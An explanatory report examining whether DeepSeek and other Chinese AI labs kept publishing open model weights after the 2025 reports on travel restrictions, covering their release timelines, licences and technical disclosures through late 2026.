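# Did DeepSeek and other Chinese labs keep releasing open weights after the 2025 travel reports?

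## The travel reports of early 2025 and the forecast they prompted

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, in 2023 as an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that anyone could download and run for free. The e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu also release models this way. In February and March 2025, two press reports described limits on foreign travel by Chinese AI staff. Some observers therefore expected the Chinese government to treat the country's leading labs as security assets and stop them from releasing their best models for free.

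### Open weights

A trained language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer releases open weights when it publishes that file for anyone to download and run. The usual alternative is hosted access, where the file stays on the developer's servers and people use the model through a website, app or programming interface (API). A developer that offers only hosted access can log requests, refuse customers, change the model or switch it off. People who have downloaded the weights can run the model without the developer's cooperation and retrain it for purposes the developer dislikes.

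Open-weight models are usually not fully open source, although newspapers often call them "open-source". Full open source would also include the training code and either the training data or enough information about it for a competent outsider to rebuild the model. Developers of open-weight models usually keep the code and data private. A foreign lab that downloads the weights therefore gets a finished model whose design it can study, but not the full training method or the engineers' knowledge of what failed during development.

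Publication is also irreversible. The developer can delete the file from its own page, but every downloaded copy keeps working, and anyone who has one can post it again. A government that wants to keep a model inside the country has to act before the release.

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, the same day it offered the model through its app and API. DeepSeek trained R1, a "reasoning" model, to work through a problem in steps before answering. Four weeks after the release, Liang attended President Xi Jinping's symposium for private entrepreneurs in Beijing. News footage reproduced in The Korea Times' *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (2025) shows him there alongside Tencent's Pony Ma.

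### The two travel reports

The Wall Street Journal published its report on 28 February 2025, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to the Reuters summary, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Executives in AI and other sensitive industries, such as robotics, were to visit the US and its allies only when absolutely necessary. Those who did go had to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards on what they had done and whom they had met.

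Officials feared that travellers would disclose confidential information about China's progress and that the United States would have an executive detained as a bargaining chip. The Journal recalled that Canada had held a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* also cites the Journal on a fear that American companies might acquire valuable technology. The Journal reported that Liang had declined an invitation to the February AI summit in Paris and that the founder of another large AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024. In Timsina's summary, only the cancelled trip followed instructions from Beijing.

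Nover (2025), writing for GZERO, traced the warnings to officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang and noted that there was no official travel ban. Such guidance can put heavy pressure on a company that depends on officials' goodwill, but the traveller still makes the decision.

In mid-March Juro Osawa and Qianer Liu reported on DeepSeek alone, in The Information's *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* (2025). Three people familiar with the company told them that its executives had barred some research and development staff from travelling abroad freely. According to NDTV's summary of the article, High-Flyer was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval.

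Two other people told Osawa and Liu that the Zhejiang provincial government had begun to screen potential investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person. The timing makes sense, because DeepSeek had never taken outside money, partly to avoid pressure to commercialise its products too quickly, and The Information had reported only in February that the company was considering outside investment.

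The story is weakest on who ordered the travel limits. Osawa and Liu's sources said company executives imposed them. The Decoder noted that nobody had confirmed whether the decision came from management or the state, and that the number of people affected was unknown. That number was probably small, since DeepSeek had about 130 employees and High-Flyer about 200. A newly famous company also has its own reasons to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters. The investor screening is better evidence of state involvement, because the sources attributed it to a government.

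In The Information's article, the phrase "national treasure" is the reporters' own comparison. NDTV wrongly wrote that Xi's administration had given DeepSeek that label. An official designation would have been a much stronger sign of what Beijing intended.

### From advice to approval

By 2026 there was less doubt that the government was deciding who could travel. On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun requiring top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before going abroad. Previously, some engineers at private companies had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission, according to the fuller text of the report in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026).

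Chinese state-owned enterprises have long held the passports of their senior executives, and nuclear scientists and prominent university researchers have faced travel restrictions for years. Extending such controls to private firms was unusual. Officials were also choosing people individually, by how important they judged them to be to the country, rather than simply by rank or employer. Those told of the restrictions included founders, researchers and executives. Bloomberg could not establish how widely the rule applied. Its sources were anonymous, neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to its requests for comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). In a separate case, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two co-founders of Manus, an AI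 company that had moved from China to Singapore, from leaving the country while they investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta.

China later published a regulation on exit and entry, though it addresses a different situation. Premier Li Qiang signed the State Council decree, which Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) announced on 31 July and which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and other departments to bar citizens from leaving China if they violate export-control or technology import-export rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on how long the ban can last. Under Article 6, the deciding authority must give the person written reasons and explain how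 to seek redress, unless notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, read these provisions narrowly. They think the decree creates no new system of exit approval and that the authorities may not stop anyone solely because of an occupation or employer. If they are right, the approval that Bloomberg described must rest on some other authority. The lawyers still advise AI researchers, among others, to check before travelling whether what they know falls under export controls, and they single out moves to overseas competitors as needing close review. How much the decree affects AI labs will depend partly on how far those controls come to cover models.

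Others expect China to apply the curbs more broadly. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that the security and criminal grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted" (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Chong said outsiders would learn how China uses the power only once there were cases.

Less than two weeks after the decree took effect, Bloomberg reported that the approval requirement had spread to the families of certain AI and semiconductor executives whose work officials regard as vital to national security. These executives now need government approval for their spouses and children to go abroad, even briefly, as Huang (黃, 2026) recounts in *怕都跑去美國？* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. Bloomberg's sources did not describe a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the families of all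 restricted staff. The sources expected officials to add more people over time.

Apart from the decree, nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. But they agree that travel rules were tightening, and having to get permission for a trip is much stricter than having to report it.

### The securitization forecast

The securitization forecast is the prediction that the Chinese state would treat leading AI labs as security assets, and would therefore restrict both their staff's movement and their open releases. The reasoning is that officials who worry about what a researcher might disclose abroad should worry more about a file that contains the whole model and that any American rival can download. The investor screening also supports the forecast, since a government that checks who may invest in a lab seems unlikely to let the lab give away its main product. The Decoder wrote at the time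 that the reported measures "contrast sharply" with DeepSeek's public image as an advocate of open source.

But the travel reports are weaker evidence than they seem that Chinese labs would stop releasing open weights. Weights contain the results of work a lab has already finished. An engineer also knows about the training data, the failed experiments and the plans for the next model, and a competitor who hires the engineer gains much of that knowledge. A government could therefore sensibly restrict engineers' travel while still letting labs release their models. Keeping weights closed also would not have addressed every fear in the Journal's report, such as the arrest of an executive abroad.

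The forecast therefore contains two predictions, one about researchers' travel and one about open weights, and the first can come true without the second. By March 2025, DeepSeek had reportedly restricted some of its researchers' travel, but R1's weights were still free to download, and The Decoder noted that Chinese local governments were building DeepSeek's open models into their own systems. Tighter travel rules in 2026 are thus good evidence that the state values these researchers highly, but much weaker evidence of what it wants done with the weights.

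Beijing also had reasons, visible in early 2025, to leave the releases alone. One was prestige. R1 had turned a little-known company into a national success within weeks. According to Timsina, Xi urged technology leaders at the February symposium to "show their talent" and to have confidence in China's model and market. Ending the open releases right afterwards would have fit poorly with that message.

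Adoption abroad was another, and probably the strongest. The Information reported on 4 February that American cloud providers had moved quickly to offer R1 to their customers, and in March that European banks were trying out DeepSeek's technology. Open weights made much of this possible, because a Western company unwilling to send its data to China could run the same model on a server at home. If DeepSeek had offered only hosted access, it would have lost many of those users, and China would have lost whatever influence comes with them.

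The argument from recruitment is less certain. Bloomberg warned in May 2026 that travel restrictions could make it harder for Chinese firms to hire and keep talent, and could push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers. Published models and papers help researchers build a reputation abroad even when they cannot attend conferences there. If the state also stopped them from publishing, these jobs would become even less attractive. It is hard to know whether officials give this much weight.

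None of these arguments rules the forecast out. They are strongest for models that are useful and impressive without being dangerous, and a government that was happy to see R1 on foreign servers might object to releasing a model that could hack its own ministries. The forecast also had no deadline, so its supporters can respond to each new release by saying that the closure is still coming. A cut-off in December 2026 seems fair, since it gives the forecast about 21 months in a period when AI capabilities grew very fast.

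### Four measures for the test

R1 is the baseline. The measures below apply to each lab's flagship, its most capable generally available model at a given date. The release lag is the time between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights.

| Measure | R1, January 2025 | Result that would count for the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship weights | Published | The lab offers its flagship through hosted access only, and publishes smaller or older models at most |
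| Release lag | None | The lag grows to months, or the lab stops giving a date |
| Licence terms | MIT licence, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution | New limits on who may use the weights, above all limits by country |
| Technical detail | A paper on the training method, without the training data | The lab stops publishing papers, or leaves out methods it would once have described |

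Whether a lab publishes its flagship model's weights matters most in judging the forecast. Publishing them puts the model beyond the state's control, even after a two-month delay and with a paper that gives little detail. If a lab regularly publishes small models but keeps its flagship on its own servers, it has done much of what the forecast predicted.

Even if a lab does close its flagship model, the reason may be money. Hosted access brings in revenue, and a company that has spent heavily on training may decide it can no longer afford to let competitors serve its model for free. The forecast is about the state, so a closed flagship fully supports it only if there is some sign of state involvement, such as an order, a licensing requirement or a security review before release. Closures by several labs with different businesses within a few weeks of one another would also suggest state involvement.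 The same distinction applies to licence terms. A clause that makes large cloud companies pay is ordinary commerce, but one that excludes users in particular countries would be much harder to explain commercially.

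## What DeepSeek released after March 2025

DeepSeek kept publishing its weights. The first new release, V3-0324, came within two weeks of The Information's report on passports. By October 2026 the company had released the weights of thirteen general-purpose models and updates, all under the MIT licence and no more than about a day after the hosted launch. The only evidence that a stronger model was in use without public weights dates from November 2026 and is weak.

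### The releases in order

DeepSeek builds its models as mixtures of experts, which are networks that contain many specialised blocks and send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones that process a given token, and they largely determine how much the model costs to run.

Most dates in the table come from the release list beside DeepSeek's V3.2 announcement (DeepSeek, 2025). The list omits V4-Flash-0731, which Willison (2026) recorded on 31 July in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*. Sizes are in billions (B) or trillions (T) of parameters.

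| Release | Date | Total / active parameters | Release lag | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 25 March 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Better reasoning and web-page coding |
| R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Longer reasoning, fewer invented facts |
| V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Quick answers and step-by-step reasoning in one model |
| V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Less mixing of Chinese and English, better agents |
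| V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Sparse attention |
| V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Reasoning while using tools |
| V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | 671B / 37B | None | Very long reasoning for hard problems |
| V4-Pro (preview) | 24 April 2026 | 1.6T / 49B | None | New base model, context of a million tokens |
| V4-Flash (preview) | 24 April 2026 | 284B / 13B | None | Smaller, cheaper version of V4 |
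| V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | 304B total | None | Much better at agent tasks |
| V4-Pro-0813 | 13 August 2026 | 1.7T total | A day at most | Better agents, adjustable reasoning effort |
| V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | 552B / 8B for input, 16B for output | None | New architecture, image input |
| V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | 552B / 8B for input, 16B for output | None | Minor update |

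Some catalogues give 685 billion parameters for the 2025 models, because the published file includes an extra module that predicts further tokens. The table leaves out V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, an experimental model from August 2026 that DeepSeek retired within three weeks; it is unclear whether the company published its weights. The table also leaves out specialised models such as Prover-V2, for formal mathematical proofs, and DeepSeek-OCR, for reading documents, both of which DeepSeek released for download in 2025.

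DeepSeek's licences became more permissive, contrary to the forecast. It released the original V3 in December 2024 under its own model licence, which forbade a list of uses, but has used the MIT licence since V3-0324. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) thought this notable at a time when other developers' licences were becoming "more bespoke and exclusionary".

### The cases that looked like closure

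DeepSeek published the weights of V3.2-Speciale, its strongest reasoning model, and reported gold-medal-level results from it at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and three other contests. The announcement linked to the weights but called the model "API-only for now", which meant only that it was not in the app. DeepSeek's hosted version ran at a temporary address that expired on 15 December 2025. After that, people needed the published weights to keep using the model.

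V4 was a harder test of whether DeepSeek would keep releasing weights, because it was the company's first new base model since V3. The releases in between had modified or further trained V3-generation models. In its launch note, DeepSeek (2026) claimed that V4-Pro rivalled the best closed models and trailed only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in world knowledge. It published the weights of both V4 versions that day. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model yet, at more than twice the size of V3.2. If officials had wanted to keep a leading Chinese model in China, V4 was the obvious one to block.

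When DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Pro through its API on 12 August, Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, could not confirm that the weights would follow. In its launch note, DeepSeek (2026) described prices and agent features but did not mention weights. Willison then updated his post to report an 893-gigabyte file on Hugging Face, where DeepSeek posts its models. NVIDIA (2026) dates that file to 13 August, so the weights came at most a day after the API release, and part of that gap may be the time difference between China and California.

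DeepSeek published the weights and a technical report when it launched V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek (2026) reported benchmark results ahead of its flagship, V4-Pro, and announced that it was phasing V4-Pro out. The new design uses 8 billion active parameters to read the input and 16 billion to write the output. It also shrinks the cache, the stored results that save a model from reprocessing earlier text, to a quarter of its former size in the chips' fast memory. The smaller cache helps agents, which reread long histories at every step. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, V4.1-Flash rivalled Anthropic's Opus 5 at coding but trailed on hard reasoning.

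DeepSeek had planned to redirect all V4-Pro requests to V4.1-Flash from 14 September. A day after the announcement, DoNews' *DeepSeek推迟V4 Pro下线至9月14日并延续API服务* (2026), a machine-written brief, reported that the company would keep V4-Pro running instead. Neither decision affected people running downloaded copies of V4-Pro.

On 8 November, the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026) reported that DeepSeek had begun testing V4.1-Pro on some users under the existing V4-Pro name. The main evidence was a private benchmark run by a developer of the agent software LobeHub, in which the hosted model solved 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version. The site expected a launch within days, but DeepSeek's release list shows none. If the report is right, some users had a better model than anyone could download. V4.1-Pro does not yet count as a closed flagship, because a limited test is not general availability.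 It would if DeepSeek released it to all users without publishing the weights. That has become easier to imagine since December 2026, when the company adopted a risk policy that requires separate approval for publishing weights (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026).

### Sparse attention, a method DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek explained the sparse attention in V3.2 while the technique was still new and valuable. Such explanations are the best check on whether the lab became secretive about how it makes its models, since it could do so and still publish weights.

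When a language model processes a token, its attention mechanism compares that token with every earlier one and draws information from the relevant ones. Long documents take a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a prompt twice as long needs about four times as many.

DeepSeek added a small, cheap network, called the lightning indexer, that decides which comparisons are worth making. For the current token *t* and each earlier token *s*, it computes a score:

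I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) · ReLU( q(t, j) · k(s) )

Here k(s) is a short list of numbers that describes the earlier token, and q(t, j) is a similar list that describes what would be relevant to the current token. The indexer has several "heads", numbered *j*, each of which checks for a different kind of relevance. The product of the two lists measures how well they match, ReLU turns negative matches into zero, and the weights w(t, j) set how much each head counts. The model then keeps the *k* tokens with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. In the V3.2 technical report, *k* is 2,048.

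V3.2 handles contexts of up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, sparse attention cuts the comparisons needed for the last token from 131,072 with ordinary attention to 2,048, which is 64 times fewer. The reduction is smaller for earlier tokens, and there is none for the first 2,048, because they have no extra tokens to skip. Over the whole context, the total falls from about 8.6 billion comparisons to 266 million, or roughly 32 times fewer.

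Total computation falls by less than that because the indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with the square of the context length. The indexer limits this work by using few heads and low-precision numbers. DeepSeek cut its API prices by more than half when it launched V3.2-Exp.

The researchers added the method to an existing model, V3.1-Terminus. They first froze the model and trained only the indexer to imitate the pattern of the full attention, using 2.1 billion tokens. Then they switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens so that it could adapt to attending to fewer tokens. The resulting model scored about as well as V3.1-Terminus on most benchmarks.

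A competitor could follow this recipe, and DeepSeek kept building on it. DeepSeek's launch note for V4 lists sparse attention, now combined with a way of compressing tokens, as part of the new architecture. The company had thus published a central component of its next flagship about seven months before the model launched.

### The R1 paper in *Nature*

On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published Guo and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a revised version of DeepSeek's January preprint. The journal described R1 as the first major language model to go through peer review. Eight referees reviewed the paper, and *Nature* published their exchanges with the researchers.

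The method at the centre of the paper is group relative policy optimization. Reinforcement learning means letting a model try things and rewarding what works. The difficulty is deciding how good a result is, since solving an easy problem deserves less credit than solving a hard one. The usual approach trains a second large model to predict the reward that each attempt should earn. DeepSeek's method does without it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer competes against the average of its group:

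Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards in the group) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

Answer *i* has reward rᵢ and advantage Aᵢ. Suppose the model answers a maths question four times and a checking program scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the tokens in the two correct answers more likely and those in the two wrong answers less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small and stop the model from changing too much from an earlier version of itself.

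If only one of the four answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from. DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers to train R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that learned without any worked examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

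The referees asked for more information than the preprint contained about the training data, safety, and whether the model had already seen the benchmark questions. The researchers added counts of the problems they had used, including about 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in coding. They described how they had filtered test questions out of the training data, and they tested R1 on benchmarks released after it. They also added a safety evaluation and toned down language that had made the model sound human.

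The paper gave a training cost, $294,000, for the first time. That is 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Newspapers repeated the number widely, but it covers only the step from the V3 base model to R1. DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 itself at about $5.6 million. Neither figure includes salaries, failed experiments or the purchase of chips.

The referees also raised OpenAI's January 2025 claim that it had evidence DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. They acknowledged that the V3 base model had learned from web pages, some containing text written by OpenAI's models, but said they had not added such text on purpose. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the training data. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees,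 told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure, but that other labs' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested the method worked without OpenAI's outputs.

This paper is weaker evidence about the securitization forecast than its fame suggests. DeepSeek had described group relative policy optimization in February 2024 and R1 in January 2025, so by September its rivals had known the main ideas for months. A government that wanted to protect DeepSeek's secrets would have had little reason to object to the paper. The technical reports on V3.2 and V4.1-Flash are stronger evidence about secrecy, because DeepSeek published new designs at the same time as the models that used them.

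### What stayed private

DeepSeek never released the full training data or the training code for any of these models, and it had kept both private before March 2025 as well. For R1, it published samples of the problems and statistics.

DeepSeek became more open about the software it uses to run its models for customers, which it released as DeepInfer in October 2026. Brand and Lambert called this the first time a leading lab had shared such a tool, and expected other hosting companies to adopt it quickly. On 2 December DeepSeek added a version for Huawei's Ascend chips. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese institute CCID, said in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？* (崔, 2026) that some parts of the full online service were still private, including the system that shares cached results between machines. Those parts matter mainly to companies serving very large numbers of users.

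### Why V4 took so long

DeepSeek's record is weakest on speed. V4 came sixteen months after V3, and the company released no new general-purpose model between 1 December 2025 and 24 April 2026. The press expected a model called R2 in the spring of 2025, but it never appeared under that name. Someone who believed the forecast could reasonably have wondered whether officials were holding models back.

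Reports mostly attribute the delays to chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's after R1. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*, the company could not complete a successful training run on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* relays a similar explanation for V4 from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The account, which had a motive to make a delay look deliberate, presented it as a strategic move towards self-reliance. But Fortune (2026) also reported that DeepSeek had worked closely with Huawei to get V4 running on Ascend chips, and The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* cites Reuters for Huawei's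 statement that its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training.

If these accounts are right, officials delayed DeepSeek's models by pushing the company towards domestic hardware, but DeepSeek published the weights once the models were ready. The forecast had predicted a different kind of state influence on its releases.

DeepSeek probably had problems besides a lack of chips. Fortune, citing the Financial Times, reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek needed to raise money to stop its researchers from leaving for labs with larger valuations. Better engineering only partly relieves the chip shortage. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a Chinese lab with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. Releasing open weights helps a little because other companies can then host the model on their own machines.

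The pace of releases picked up in the second half of 2026, with five between 31 July and 17 October. The Huawei version of DeepInfer may help speed it up further. DeepSeek reported it was already handling a large volume of V4.1-Flash traffic on Ascend chips, with half of requests getting their first token within 277 milliseconds. Zhong expects moving such work to domestic chips could free some of the most advanced processors for training.

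## What Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu released

The other three labs also kept publishing large models, though none was as consistently open as DeepSeek. In late November 2026, anyone could download Moonshot's flagship, but not Alibaba's. Zhipu had promised the weights of its newest model without giving a date. Moonshot and Zhipu had written their own licences for their top models, with conditions for large hosting companies.

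The table covers the main flagships and leaves out smaller models and several updates.

| Model | Hosted launch | Total / active parameters | Weights | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | | | | |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 235B / 22B | Open, Apache 2.0 | None |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 1T total | Closed | No release |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | February 2026 | 397B / 17B | Open | None |
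| Qwen3.7-Max | By July 2026 | Undisclosed | Closed | No release |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 August 2026 | 2.4T total | Open, text only | Within a week |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | 2.4T total | Closed | No release |
| **Moonshot** | | | | |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1T / 32B | Open, modified MIT | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 1T / 32B | Open, modified MIT | None |
| Kimi K3 | Mid-July 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Open, own licence | One to two weeks |
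| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 2.8T / 104B | Open, own licence | About 12 days |
| **Zhipu** | | | | |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355B / 32B | Open, MIT | None |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744B / 40B | Open, MIT | None |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | – | Open, MIT | None |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | Same base as GLM-5.2 | Open, own licence | Two weeks |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November 2026 | Over 700B total | Promised | No date |

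### Alibaba's closed top tier

Alibaba was already keeping its largest Qwen models, called "Max", closed before the travel reports. Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, was available only through hosted access, so keeping Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025 was not a change of policy. Alibaba published strong image and audio models around the same time.

Alibaba's policy on the models below Max did change. In February 2026 it still published Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code* describes that model as the last open flagship before Qwen3.7-Max. In the next generation, Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview closed. It published only the less capable 27B and 35B versions, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Qwen3.7-Max was closed too. During those months, Alibaba did much of what the securitization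 forecast had predicted.

Alibaba then reversed course. It unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August and published the weights within a week, the first time it had done so for a Max model. The downloadable version handled only text, however, while the hosted model could also read images, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) reports that Alibaba also published the smaller Qwen3.8-Flash on 26 August.

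Alibaba released the weights of its flagship model for only one generation. On 16 November it launched Qwen4-Max through its API and apps without releasing the weights. It promised smaller versions of the series soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba's strongest open model is now the text-only Qwen3.8-Max, one generation behind its flagship.

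*Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba, as a safety measure, removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. That alone does not explain why the weights stayed closed. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot had made a similar cut to hacking data a few weeks earlier so that it could publish the weights.

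### Moonshot's charge for large hosts

Moonshot published the weights of every model in the table, but its licences became stricter. It released Kimi K2 under the MIT licence with one added condition. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display "Kimi K2" prominently.

The Moonshot AI licence for K3 keeps that rule, with the new name, and adds one for "model as a service" businesses, which let customers send their own prompts to a model or fine-tune it. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all of the group's revenue, so a hosting company with $25 million in sales would need an agreement even if K3 brought in very little. The licence exempts internal use, so a bank with billions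 in revenue could run K3 solely for its own staff without an agreement.

These terms don't depend on where the user is, so they count as ordinary commerce under the licence measure. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".

Moonshot went from publishing weights at launch to publishing them about two weeks later. It introduced K3 in mid-July 2026 and published the weights on the 27th. When it launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the full weights by 4 November. They appeared on 5 November Beijing time, when it was still the 4th in California. Two weeks gives a lab a short period of exclusive sales and some time for further testing, but only a delay of months would count for the forecast.

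The releases have also remained technically detailed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card describes the design layer by layer. Of the model's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries forward a compact running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. The other 24 use a form of full attention, which lets the model look up exact details from much earlier in the text. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 specialised blocks. Moonshot had already released Kimi Linear, a small model with Kimi Delta Attention, in the autumn of 2025, so competitors had months to study a central part of K3 before it launched.

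K3's open version is a 1.56-terabyte file, so hardly anyone can run it at home. Most people who use it will do so through a hosting company, and Moonshot asks those companies in its licence to negotiate with it.

### Zhipu's delays for safety

Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, stayed with the MIT licence for longer. Its February flagship, GLM-5, had 744 billion parameters, and Digital Applied reports that it could run on Huawei's Ascend and other Chinese chips. GLM-5.1 followed under the same licence, according to Tech and Business' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.1 Language Model Under MIT License*. For GLM-5.2 in June 2026, Zhipu advertised no "regional limits" in the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes. The forecast had predicted almost the opposite for licences.

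GLM-5.3 was the first to come with a delay and a custom licence. Zhipu launched it on 14 August and planned to release the weights two weeks later, after more safety evaluation, according to TechNode (2026). The company said the model's hacking ability had improved faster than expected during the last stage of training. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), citing an American government account, reports that the weights came out on schedule. Zhipu also published a 320B version, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the ordinary MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* identifies this version as a model that had been circulating anonymously as "Ox Alpha".

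noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the single condition that the GLM-5.3 licence adds. A model-as-a-service business whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion over twelve months must pass a Zhipu security review before any commercial use, and Zhipu decides what the review involves. The threshold is 500 times Moonshot's, so it affects only the world's biggest companies. The condition is harder to classify than Moonshot's because it concerns security, but it also gives Zhipu a strong position in negotiations with the customers who can pay most. Amazon is far above the threshold. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) links to an October report that Amazon's Bedrock service had added GLM-5.3 and would share the revenue with Zhipu according to use.

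Zhipu's GLM-5.4 runs one group of layers several times, which makes the network deeper without adding parameters. On 23 November Zhipu opened the model to subscribers of its coding plan and held back the regular API until it had finished a safety assessment. It no longer gave a date for releasing the weights, but planned to release them "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening" (quoted in *GLM-5.4*, Willison, 2026).

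An undated promise supports the forecast, but only weakly this soon after launch. A delay of many months would matter because models age quickly. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* page ranks that model 13th of 158 at its release in February 2026 and 83rd of 242 since. Zhipu is already preparing a successor, GLM-5.5, which has more than 3 trillion parameters and was expected in December, according to 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). If Zhipu launches GLM-5.5 before publishing GLM-5.4's weights, safety work will be a less convincing explanation for the delay.

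### Money or the state

Qwen4-Max is the clearest case of a closed flagship, and either state pressure or the need for revenue could explain why it is closed. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Chinese officials were consulting Alibaba and others on a plan to stop foreigners from downloading the most advanced models while still letting them use those models online. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed is consistent with that plan, but also with wanting to sell API access.

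The timing suggests that money is a more likely reason than state pressure for labs to close their models. Alibaba published Qwen3.8-Max a few weeks after those talks, which would have been odd if officials had told it to keep its best models in China. Moonshot then published K3.1 Pro during a public consultation on tighter export rules. If the state was pressing labs to close their flagships that autumn, it either exempted Moonshot or failed to persuade it. Alibaba had also closed its Max models long before the talks and the consultation, and during 2026 it began charging for Qwen Code, its programming tool.

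Alibaba has a particular reason to keep a flagship model closed, because it owns a large cloud business and loses sales when competitors host its models. But open models can also help that business. Webster suggests that people who build on Qwen might buy more Chinese cloud services. Publishing the smaller models and selling access to the largest one is a reasonable way to attract some of those customers while losing fewer sales to competitors.

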